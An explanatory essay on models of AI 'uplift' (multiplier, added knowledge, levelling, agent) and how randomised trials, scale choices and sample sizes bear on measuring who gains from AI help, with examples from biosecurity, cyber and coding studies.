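# Does AI multiply expertise, supply it or level it? Models of AI uplift and what they predict for misuse and defence

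## What uplift is and why it matters who gets it

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with an AI system's help and what the same kind of person can do without it. The term is used mostly in discussions of misuse, where the worry is that a chatbot might enable someone to make a weapon or break into a network when they could not have done so otherwise. AI companies now base release decisions partly on uplift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, commits it to hold back any model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Uplift also occurs in ordinary work, and an economist who times programmers with and without an AI tool is measuring the same quantity.

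Researchers disagree about who gets the uplift. An AI system might most help people who are already skilled at a task, most help those who are unskilled, or make a person's own skill irrelevant. Each possibility implies a different group of people to worry about and different ways to stop them.

### A comparison with a baseline

Suppose someone asks an AI system how to stop a kitchen tap from dripping, and it gives faultless instructions. This doesn't yet show uplift, because a five-minute video might have worked just as well. To measure uplift, one would give a hundred people with dripping taps access to the internet, give a hundred similar people the internet plus the AI system, and compare how many in each group fix their taps. If seventy people succeed in each group, the uplift is zero, no matter how well the system would do in a plumbing exam.

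*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety testers usually stop once a model has produced dangerous content, without asking whether a user could do anything with it or could have found it with a search engine.

The baseline is whatever tools the comparison group has, usually the internet without AI, and it is hard to choose. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed sixteen researchers who run uplift trials, one of whom pointed out that programmers already had software that completed their lines of code before AI coding assistants arrived. Baselines also change as everyday tools incorporate AI. If researchers compare each new model only with the previous one, every step can look harmless while the total uplift grows, which another interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations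 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same warning and emphasises it most for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them.

One solution is to fix the baseline at a past date. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A fixed baseline captures uplift that builds up gradually over many releases, but it is less useful for deciding whether one more release changes anything when similar models are already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, and one answer may not suit every decision.

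*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects competing usages of "uplift". The research organisation RAND means any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for the difference between one model and its predecessor, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies that AI helps the user, but the effect can be nil or negative, as when an AI system sends someone looking for a valve that their tap doesn't have. Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer for that reason.

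### Who counts as a novice

Whether someone is a novice, an intermediate or an expert depends on the task, not on their job title. A novice has little or no training in the task. An intermediate knows the basics but cannot reliably finish alone. An expert can do the whole task unaided and notice when it is going wrong. The same person can be an expert at one task and a novice at another. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a half-remembered protein in a public database and finding their eyes glazing over at the results.

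Researchers and companies define "novice" differently, and rarely as a complete beginner. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on participants' expertise for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biology participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject, while the nuclear group had no minimum. OpenAI's threshold counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds" in an earlier version of its safety policy and gave an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example. Any claim that AI does or doesn't help novices therefore needs to define the term, since a new biology graduate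 belongs to the group Anthropic was worried about but is too qualified for the biology group in Gupta and colleagues' trial.

Skill at using AI also affects uplift, separately from knowledge of the task. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in someone who had never used such a tool, and perhaps a good deal in the same person six months later. Getting the best performance a model is capable of, through prompting, checking and follow-up, is called elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, lists factors that can change a trial's result even when participants' knowledge of the task stays the same. Training participants in AI use or giving them several models to check against each other can raise the result, while safeguards that block answers to their questions can lower it. A trial of untrained users may therefore represent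 today's public fairly well but understate what a patient attacker could get from the same model next year.

### Instructions, know-how and agents

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how tight a nut on a tap should be when the instructions say "snug". It is the main reason to doubt that good advice makes a capable practitioner. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes kinds of tacit knowledge, which helps in guessing what AI can replace. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, like the muscle memory for using a pipette, and he expected written advice to do little to replace it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of tricks that could be written down but haven't been, while "communal" tacit knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. He thought an AI system that draws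 on many fields and tailors its answers might supply a fair amount of the weak and communal kinds.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its definitions. Knowledge-based uplift means that a person can describe or plan a procedure better, while "real uplift" means that a previously unskilled person can competently carry it out.

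The gap matters most for a threshold task, one that counts only if somebody completes it. Small improvements to an essay help its reader a little, but a bridge across nine-tenths of a river carries no traffic. On a threshold task, AI help can improve every part of the work and have no practical effect until the user reaches the minimum skill, when the whole effect arrives at once. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing assisted performance by unassisted performance. When the user could do nothing alone, the divisor is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

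A chat assistant only gives advice, which the user has to understand and then carry out. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running programs, reading the results and trying again. If it also has the knowledge that the job needs, it is a knowledge-carrying agent, and the user needs to supply little more than a goal. An agent can, in principle, do the whole of a task that takes place inside a computer, but a physical job like fixing a tap still needs somebody with a wrench, or a robot. In 2023, Sandbrink foresaw a progression from AI systems that teach, to ones that troubleshoot experiments, to ones that break a project into pieces and direct laboratory machines, at which point even somatic knowledge may stop being a barrier.

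### Four claims about who gains

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the size of uplift may depend on the user's starting expertise. The rival models describe different ways it could. For example, a professional legal translator and a student with a year of evening classes might each need to translate a Spanish contract into English.

According to the multiplier model, AI scales the skill a user already has, so the translator gains more than the student. She can ask about the one ambiguous clause and recognise a bad answer that the student would accept.

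In the added-knowledge model, AI gives the translator and the student a similar amount of knowledge, such as the standard English equivalents of Spanish legal terms. The translator could have managed without it, but the student might not be able to do the job at all.

On the levelling model, AI pulls weaker users towards its own level. The student's draft comes out about as good as the system's, which is much better than he would have written alone. The translator's improves slightly or not at all, so the gap between them shrinks.

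The last possibility is that the AI does the work itself. Either of them can give the contract to an agent that has the necessary knowledge and get a translation back, and the translation hardly depends on who sent the contract.

These claims are not mutually exclusive, and different ones may hold for different tasks, or for the same task a year apart. They are easy to confuse because beginners can improve under all of them. A trial that recruits only beginners can show that AI helps them without showing whether experts would have gained more. To find that out, a trial has to include both groups and test for an interaction effect, meaning a difference in the size of AI's effect between them.

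Much of the vocabulary is older than chatbots, and the older terms tend to imply one of the models. "Force multiplier" is a military term for things like good reconnaissance or aerial refuelling, which let the same troops achieve what would otherwise take many more. It implies that there is already a force to multiply. "Script kiddie" is derogatory hackers' slang from the 1990s for someone who runs attack programs that others wrote, without understanding how they work. The expertise is in the tool, much as it is for a person with a knowledge-carrying agent. Labour economists, also in the 1990s, called technology "skill-biased" if it raised the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, and used the idea to explain why the pay gap between American graduates and everyone else widened as computers spread. "Uplift" itself was used earlier in marketing for the extra sales that an advertisement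 causes, beyond those that would have happened anyway.

### Lowering the bar and raising the ceiling

AI could make misuse worse in two ways. It could lower the bar, by reducing the skill needed for harms that experts already know how to cause, or raise the ceiling, by enabling worse harm than the most skilled people can cause now. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expresses both fears in an essay that Transformer quotes. He writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and adds that people with expertise may become able to cause destruction on a larger scale than before.

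Sandbrink argued that language models, the systems behind chatbots, would mainly lower the bar to misuse, because they make existing knowledge easier to reach. Biological design tools, which are specialised programs trained on biological data to propose designs such as new proteins, would mainly raise the ceiling on the harm that sophisticated groups could cause. He was most concerned about the combination, in which more people could reach that higher ceiling, and he suggested that language models might bring this about by letting users run design tools in plain English. The division between the two was therefore never strict, and AI agents that operate specialist software for users weaken it further.

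AI can also help experts without increasing the worst harm they can do. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, reports that OpenAI named two routes to biological misuse of one of its agents, "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement". Expert enhancement means making it easier for experts to create, modify or deploy *known* threats. An expert who can do a year's work in a month is more dangerous, but the worst harm she can do may be unchanged.

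Company thresholds follow these lines fairly closely. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns models that help novices create known threats. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach this threshold, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was more worried about people copying what experts already understood than about wholly new threats. Anthropic has a separate threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of changes to company documents, CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic reworded it to cover models that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but on a plain reading it shifts the threshold from multiplying a team's expertise to supplying it.

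### Why an average is not enough

Uplift is how much a tool helps a person, which is different from how much risk it adds to the world. A tool that doubles a minute chance of success has a large uplift ratio but may add very little risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a scenario's risk without language models (the baseline risk), then the risk the models add (the marginal risk). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for stating the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

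The average gain can mislead even in absolute terms. Imagine a hundred people attempting a threshold task that succeeds only at a score of 60 or more: ninety novices who score 20 and ten experts who score 55. A tool that adds 4 points to everybody's score raises the average by 4, and all hundred still fail. A tool that adds 40 points to each expert and nothing to anyone else also raises the average by 4, but ten people succeed. Ten people also succeed if the 40 points go instead to the ten novices who are best at using the tool, but these ten come from a group that nobody had reason to watch. Real novices outnumber experts by far more than nine to one, so a gain that lifts even a small share of them past the threshold could create more capable people than any gain among the experts.

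People who are able to cause serious harm do not necessarily want to. Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people have both the skill and the desire to carry one out. Amodei's first fear is about the much larger number who lack the skill, a few of whom may have the desire.

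## The models as equations, and how a trial could tell them apart

Each of the four claims about who gains from AI can be written as a line of algebra. The equations predict different numbers of people who can do a particular task, and they make it clearer what a trial would have to measure to choose between the claims. The worked examples use invented numbers unless the text names a source. They illustrate how the models behave and are not estimates.

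### Four equations

Let *s* be a user's skill at a task without AI, and let *a* be the AI system's own skill at the task, on the same scale.

In the multiplier model, a user with skill *s* performs at *m × s* with AI, where *m* is greater than 1. If *m* is 2, an expert at 80 gains 80 points, a beginner at 5 gains 5, and somebody with no skill gains nothing.

In the added-knowledge model, the user performs at *s + k*. Everybody gains *k*, whether they start at 5 or at 80.

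In the levelling model, the user performs at *s + b(a − s)* if the AI is better than the user, and at *s* otherwise. The term *a − s* is the distance between the user's skill and the AI's, and *b*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of that distance that the user makes up with the AI's help. The expression equals *(1 − b)s + ba*, a weighted average of the user's skill and the AI's. If *b* is 0.8, the user's own skill has a weight of only a fifth, so the gap between two users who both start below the AI shrinks to a fifth of its original size.

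With a knowledge-carrying agent, performance is the larger of *s* and *a*, because people who are better than the agent do the job themselves and everyone else hands it over. This is the levelling equation with *b* equal to 1, so the two models differ only in how much of the AI's skill is lost when it has to pass through the user. With a chat assistant, much of it could be lost, since the user may ask the wrong question or misread the answer. Anything that makes users better at asking questions and understanding the answers moves *b* towards 1 and makes a levelling tool behave more like an agent.

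The models give different lines on a graph with people's skill without AI on the horizontal axis and their performance with AI on the vertical axis. If AI had no effect, everyone would fall on a 45-degree line from the origin. A multiplier gives a steeper line from the origin, and added knowledge gives a line above the 45-degree line and parallel to it. Levelling gives a flatter line that starts high and meets the 45-degree line at the AI's own level, while an agent gives a horizontal line up to that point. A trial therefore has to measure how much assisted performance rises for each extra point of unassisted skill. The rise is more than a point for a multiplier, exactly a point for added knowledge, a fraction of a point for levelling and zero for an agent.

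### The same population under each model

Suppose a task needs a skill of 70, and a country has 1,000,000 novices at 5, 10,000 intermediates at 40 and 100 experts at 80. Without AI, only the experts can do the task. The table shows what happens when everyone has AI.

| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts | People able to do a task needing 70 | People able to do a task needing 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
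| No AI | 5 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Multiplier (*m* = 2) | 10 | 80 | 160 | 10,100 | 100 |
| Added knowledge (*k* = 30) | 35 | 70 | 110 | 10,100 | 0 |
| Levelling (*a* = 75, *b* = 0.8) | 61 | 68 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Agent (*a* = 75) | 75 | 75 | 80 | 1,010,100 | 0 |

The multiplier and the added knowledge let the same 10,100 people do the task, but they affect the experts quite differently. With these numbers, only the multiplier lets anyone do the harder task and so raises the ceiling on what people can do. An agent could raise it too, but only if its own skill exceeded the best expert's.

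Under levelling, the gap between novice and expert falls from 75 to 19 and the population's average skill rises from about 5 to about 61, but no additional people can do the task. The multiplier raises the average only from about 5 to about 11, yet it makes 10,000 more people capable of the task.

Small increases in *b* change the levelling result sharply, so it isn't reassuring. If *b* rises from 0.8 to 0.86, the intermediates reach 70, and at 0.93 the million novices do too. The change is even more abrupt with an agent, which enables nobody new at a skill of 69 and everybody at 70. A multiplier would have to reach 14 before a novice could do the task.

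### What a single number leaves out

All four equations describe the user with one number and the AI with another, but people and AI systems often make different mistakes. Suppose a person can answer 60 out of 100 questions and an AI system can answer 70. If the AI can answer every question the person can, the best they can do together is 70. If the person can answer all 30 questions that the AI gets wrong, they could in principle score 100 together, as long as the person can tell when to overrule the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites mathematical work showing that a rule for combining human and AI answers generally can't beat the better of the two if it uses only their overall accuracy.

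*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for a person doing better with AI than alone, and "synergy" for the pair doing better than either the person or the AI alone. Uplift is augmentation, and synergy seems to be much rarer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did significantly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

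Those experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their averages may not hold for current systems, but they suggest that the agent and levelling equations are too simple. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that, in the pooled experiments, human involvement often lowered performance when the AI was already superior, whereas the agent equation assumes that people leave a better agent alone. The experiments also found collaboration more useful when the person started out ahead, which conflicts with the levelling equation's assumption that a user who is better than the AI gains nothing from it. A good translator, for example, can benefit from a less skilled second reader, because that reader notices different mistakes.

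### How the scale changes the verdict

Researchers can't observe skill directly, so trials usually record how many people finish a task. The same success rates can support opposite conclusions about who gained more. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and experts' from 50% to 75%. The novices' rate triples while the experts' rises by half, so novices gain more by ratio, which fits the levelling model. In percentage points, experts gain 25 and novices 10, which fits the multiplier model. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by a factor of 3.35 for novices and 3 for experts, so both groups gain about the same on that scale, as the added-knowledge model predicts.

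These calculations are all correct. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* gives a similar example, using simulated data on a company that mentors its staff to reduce quitting. Mentoring cuts quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The relative reduction is much larger for remote workers (76% against 30%), but the reduction in percentage points is larger for on-site workers (13.9 against 3.4). If the company wants to prevent the most resignations this year, it should mentor the on-site workers. The remote workers may be the better choice if it thinks the on-site workers' urge to quit is temporary and it cares about job satisfaction in general.

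More data won't remove this problem, because it comes from the arithmetic. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale. Skill affects success, and AI usually does too, so novices and experts almost always gain different amounts on some scale. Reporting that they do is therefore of little use unless the researcher names the scale. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, advises researchers to name it before they estimate anything, which also stops them from picking the scale that gives the most exciting answer.

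Readers have to watch for this even in uplift studies of a single group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The paper's uncertainty range for this figure is for an odds ratio, and the figure itself appears to be one too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is an increase of 12 percentage points, or closer to three and a half times.

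Whether AI's effect on skill is a multiplier depends on the scale used to measure skill. The logarithm of *m × s* is *log m + log s*, so if a tool doubles everyone's skill, it adds the same amount to the logarithm of everyone's skill. The same effect can therefore be a multiplier on one scale and added knowledge on another, and anyone who claims that AI "multiplies" ability has implicitly chosen a scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use driving to show how easily intuition misleads. On a 100-kilometre trip, a driver who speeds up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while one who speeds up by the same amount, from 60 to 70, saves only about 14. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, had warned psychologists that success rates have the same problem. Researchers have to specify how the rates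 depend on a hidden quantity, such as memory or skill, before they can use a difference in rates to learn anything about it.

Some findings survive any change of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that stretching or squeezing the scale can remove an interaction unless it is a crossover, in which the order of the results reverses. If AI helped novices and made experts worse, no choice of units would change that. None of the four equations produces a reversal, but two of them predict something nearly as robust. In the levelling and agent models, users above the AI's level gain exactly nothing, and a gain of zero stays zero on any scale. The multiplier and added-knowledge models don't predict a zero gain like this, so a trial can separate them only if its designers have chosen the units on other grounds, perhaps by counting hours of training or the number of jobs a person finishes in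 a month.

For questions about risk, percentage points are usually the right choice, because they convert into numbers of people. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug that cures 5% of one group of patients instead of 2%, and 10% of another group instead of 4%. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but a hundred doses produce three extra cures in the first group and six in the second. In the example of novices and experts, AI adds 25 successes for every hundred experts who use it and 10 for every hundred novices. But the invented country has far more novices, so if everyone in both groups attempted the task with AI, there would be 100,000 extra successes among the novices and 25 among the experts. A defender who can watch only a hundred people should therefore watch the experts, while one estimating how many attackers to expect should focus on the novices.

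### Floors and ceilings

A test that almost everyone fails can't show improvement among weak performers, which is called a floor effect. A test that strong performers already pass can't show improvement among them, which is called a ceiling effect. Doubling the skill of everyone in the invented population doesn't change the pass rate for a task that needs a skill of 35, because the intermediates and experts could already do it and the novices, at 10, still can't.

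*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows how a floor can affect a real trial. It followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks as they worked through a set of practical tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. According to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the trial, 5.2% of those with AI completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, or about four people against five. This is good evidence that AI didn't enable most beginners to finish, but it can't show whether AI brought those who didn't finish any closer.

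A floor or ceiling can also make one model look like another. Under the added-knowledge model, everyone in the invented population gains 30 points. On a task that needs 100 points, only experts benefit, and a researcher might conclude that AI multiplies expertise. On a task that needs 10, only novices benefit, and the same tool seems to level expertise.

Success rates have softer versions of the same limits, because they can't go below zero or above 100%. Suppose a tool triples everyone's odds of success. Someone with a 5% chance rises to about 14%, someone at 50% to 75%, and someone at 95% to about 98%. The person in the middle gains 25 points and the others 9 and 3, although the tool tripled the odds for all three. A trial could easily find that intermediates gain most for this reason alone. The finding would still matter for counting capable people, but it wouldn't show that intermediates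 are better at using AI. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floors and ceilings as only the most visible case of the scale problem, which can also mislead researchers when nobody is near either end.

### A trial that could tell them apart

A trial that could distinguish the models would recruit people at several skill levels, group them by their scores on a test of the task itself, and randomly assign AI access within each group. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) has a two-by-two design of this kind, in which experts and novices carry out rescue missions with and without a language model. Two skill levels are enough to detect an interaction between skill and AI, but not to find the level at which the gains stop. Under levelling, that is the AI's own skill level, so the trial should include intermediates and some people who are better than the AI.

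It would also need tasks of graded difficulty. The next table uses the same invented population and settings as before and shows which groups can do a task only with AI.

| Skill the task needs | 10 | 35 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | novices | nobody | intermediates | experts | experts |
| Added knowledge | novices | novices | intermediates | experts | nobody |
| Levelling | novices | novices | nobody | nobody | nobody |
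| Agent | novices | novices | novices and intermediates | nobody | nobody |

All four models give the same result on the easiest task, and the multiplier and added-knowledge models still give the same result on the task that needs 70, so researchers need the whole row of results to identify the model. Real results would be less clean, because people at the same level of skill sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, but researchers can account for that by estimating each person's ability and each task's difficulty together. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* did this for 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. The most able people still scored highest with AI, and the least able gained most. On the graph described earlier, that would be a line sloping upward at less than 45 degrees.

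In another arm of the trial, the AI would attempt every task alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) criticises the usual comparison between people alone and people with AI because it can't distinguish a tool that adds to what people do from one that replaces them. With the AI's solo score, a researcher can calculate *b* by dividing the user's gain by the gap between the user's unaided score and the AI's. On one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, novices scored 0.104 without AI and 0.413 with it, while the models alone averaged 0.411. That puts *b* at about 1, as one would expect if the novices had just passed on the models' answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone 0.211. Neither the levelling equation nor the agent equation can produce an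 assisted score higher than the AI's own. The result may be real synergy, although a few participants had found that some of the questions were online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

Tasks that the AI can't do alone are especially informative. If people merely pass on the AI's answers, they should gain only where those answers are right. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes results from Riedl and Weidmann in which the people who benefited most from AI on problems it could solve also tended to benefit most on problems it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. That counts against pure delegation, at least for the reasoning problems and older models in that study. It is also a reason for trials to measure skill at using AI, because an apparent difference between experts and novices might really be a difference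 between people who use AI every day and people who don't.

Many trials leave out experts with AI, who are the most expensive participants. Zhang and colleagues compared their novices with experts, but all of the experts worked without AI. The study can therefore show that assisted novices overtook unassisted experts on some tests, but not how much the experts would have gained from AI.

The values of *m*, *k* and *b* probably change as people learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative signs that people and AI work better together when people get feedback on whether their answers were right. AI explanations were associated with better results with this feedback and worse results without it. An afternoon-long trial without feedback may therefore underestimate what a persistent user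 could achieve. It would be better to test people at the start and again after several weeks.

### How many people it would need

The difference between novices' uplift and experts' uplift is an interaction effect, and measuring one takes a large trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial with 157 participants. On the easiest challenge, novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants gained 5, a difference of 13. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the 157 people were split equally into novices with AI, novices without it, experts with AI and experts without it, and that about 30% of people finished the task.

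For an outcome that is either success or failure, the standard deviation σ is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.46. The average uplift is the difference between the averages of two halves of the sample. Its standard error (roughly, how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth) is 2σ/√N, where N is the number of people. With 157 people, that is about 7 percentage points. The difference between the two uplifts combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is twice as large. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives this formula, 4σ/√N, which gives about 15 points here. The 13-point difference is therefore smaller than its standard error.

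Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). The true effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors away from zero. In a trial of 157 people, the uplifts would have to differ by about 41 points. To detect a difference of 13 points, the standard error would have to fall to 13 ÷ 2.8, or about 4.6 points. Setting 4σ/√N equal to that and solving for N gives about 1,560 people, or 390 in each group.

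With only 157 people, a trial has about a 14% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. An estimate has to reach about 29 points to be statistically significant in a trial of this size, so a trial that did detect the difference would exaggerate it more than twofold. A large gap between experts and novices in a small trial therefore deserves more suspicion than an uncertain result.

The "16 times" in the post's title is a rule of thumb that assumes a fairly mild interaction. If novices gain 25 points and experts 15, a trial needs 16 times as many people to detect the difference between their gains as to detect the average gain. If the gains are 30 and 10, it needs four times as many, and if they are 40 and 0, the same number is enough for both. A trial large enough to detect average uplift could therefore also detect levelling in its strongest form, where experts gain nothing, but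 it would probably miss a modest difference in either direction.

When a trial is too small to compare the groups properly, checking which group's effect is statistically significant doesn't show whether the effects differ. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes comparing groups this way as a common fallacy. In the 157-person trial, each group's own uplift has a standard error of about 10 points. If novices gained 21 points and experts 19, the novices' gain would be significant and the experts' wouldn't, and a careless reader could conclude that AI helps only novices, even though the gains differ by just 2 points.

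The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant interaction as proof that everyone gains equally. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* estimated the difference between experts' and novices' gains in victims saved at 0.435, with a standard error of 0.320. That result is consistent with no true difference and with a difference of nearly one victim.

Experts are also harder to recruit than novices. If only one participant in five is an expert, the trial needs about 2,440 people instead of 1,560 to detect the same 13 points, including nearly 490 experts. A trial that large is hardly practical for laboratory work, where Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that even small trials of practical skill can take months to plan and run.

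Researchers can recruit fewer participants if they get more information from each one. They can give partial credit for the stages of a task, set each person many tasks, or have the same people work both with AI and without it. Zhang and colleagues used the last method with ten of their participants, who alternated between the two from task to task. Each person's skill then cancels out of the comparison, which removes a large source of noise. But people may use what the AI taught them on the tasks they do alone, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

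## When expertise multiplies what the tool does

The multiplier model holds only if the user's skill changes what the AI system produces or what the user does with it. Studies of people working with AI suggest that skill helps users ask for the right thing, divide up the job, notice wrong answers and recover when the work stalls.

### How a skilled user gets more from the same tool

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python and wants a script to reconcile accounts. The accountant can say exactly which rules the script must enforce, and notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case. Somebody who knew Python but no bookkeeping might ask for a script that matches two spreadsheets and accept whatever came back.

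Skilled users also tend to give the tool a job in pieces small enough to check, so they can catch a mistake in one piece before it spreads to the rest. When a piece goes wrong, they can often guess why and change the instruction, whereas a novice may only be able to say that it still doesn't work.

Small advantages of this kind compound over a long job. In an invented example, an AI system gets each step of a ten-step job right 80% of the time. A novice who catches and fixes one in ten of its mistakes leaves 18% of steps wrong, and so has about a 14% chance of getting all ten right (0.82 to the power of ten). An expert who catches and fixes eight in ten leaves 4% of steps wrong, and has about a 66% chance. The expert is modestly more likely to get each step right (96% against 82%), but nearly five times as likely to get the whole job right.

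If the system gets 98% of steps right, the same novice finishes 83% of jobs and the same expert 96%. Checking helps less when there are fewer errors to catch, so this kind of multiplier should fade as AI systems become more reliable. It should return if people respond by giving them longer jobs. Over a hundred steps, the novice would succeed 16% of the time and the expert 67%, roughly the success rates they started with.

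### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic ran the largest study of whether skilled users get more from an agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users tell the agent what they want in ordinary language, and it edits files and runs programs. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

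A Claude model read each transcript and placed the user on one of five levels, from novice to expert, according to how well they seemed to know the task. It looked at how precisely users gave instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

Other classifiers judged whether the person had achieved their goal. For a "verified success", the transcript also had to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching change saved to the project's history, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic separately identified troubled sessions, those with errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It counted these as abandoned if they failed without producing any code.

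| | Novices | More skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

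These figures look like a multiplier because an expert's instruction sets off more work than a novice's, and the work succeeds more often. Expertise seems to help particularly with recovering from problems. Experts reached verified success more than twice as often as novices overall, but nearly four times as often in sessions that had run into trouble.

The multiplier seems to flatten, however. Verified success rises by at least 13 percentage points between novice and intermediate, but by at most 5 between intermediate and expert. In the equation *m × s*, each extra point of skill adds the same amount, so a plain multiplier wouldn't level off. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject gives most of the benefit and that deep specialisation adds only a little. The measures may exaggerate the flattening, though. Partial success is at 91–92%, so it has little room to rise. Verified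 success may also have a ceiling below 100%, because many successful sessions probably end without a test or thanks from the user.

The differences in activity also shrink after adjustment. Before it, experts had 2.4 times as many actions as novices and more than 5 times as many words. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more words, which compounds to about 40% and 60% over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the unadjusted gap therefore seems to come from experts doing different work. The success rates already include adjustments of this kind.

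### Coding skill counted for much less

People in software-related occupations were only a little more successful with Claude Code than people in other occupations. If the tool multiplied coding skill, they should have been far ahead. Among sessions that produced code, they reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. When partial success was included, the rates were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than it.

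Knowledge of programming and knowledge of the problem therefore seem to follow different models. The agent does most of the programming, so the user's coding skill matters less, as the levelling and agent equations predict. The accountant's knowledge of which rules matter still affects the result, because the agent doesn't supply it. The label "expert" can hide this difference, because a professional programmer usually has both kinds of knowledge.

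The comparison between occupations has its own weaknesses. Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions, and lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are probably not typical lawyers. Their scripts may also be simpler than an engineer's repairs to a large system. Anthropic suggests that the managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

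### What the transcripts cannot settle

The most serious limitation is that everyone in the study used Claude. Experts would have outperformed novices anyway, so their higher success rate doesn't show that they gained more from it. On the graph of unassisted skill against assisted performance, Anthropic measured only assisted performance, the vertical axis. An upward slope counts against the extreme case in which an agent's results don't depend on its user, but it is compatible with a multiplier, with added knowledge, and with levelling that leaves some of the original gap.

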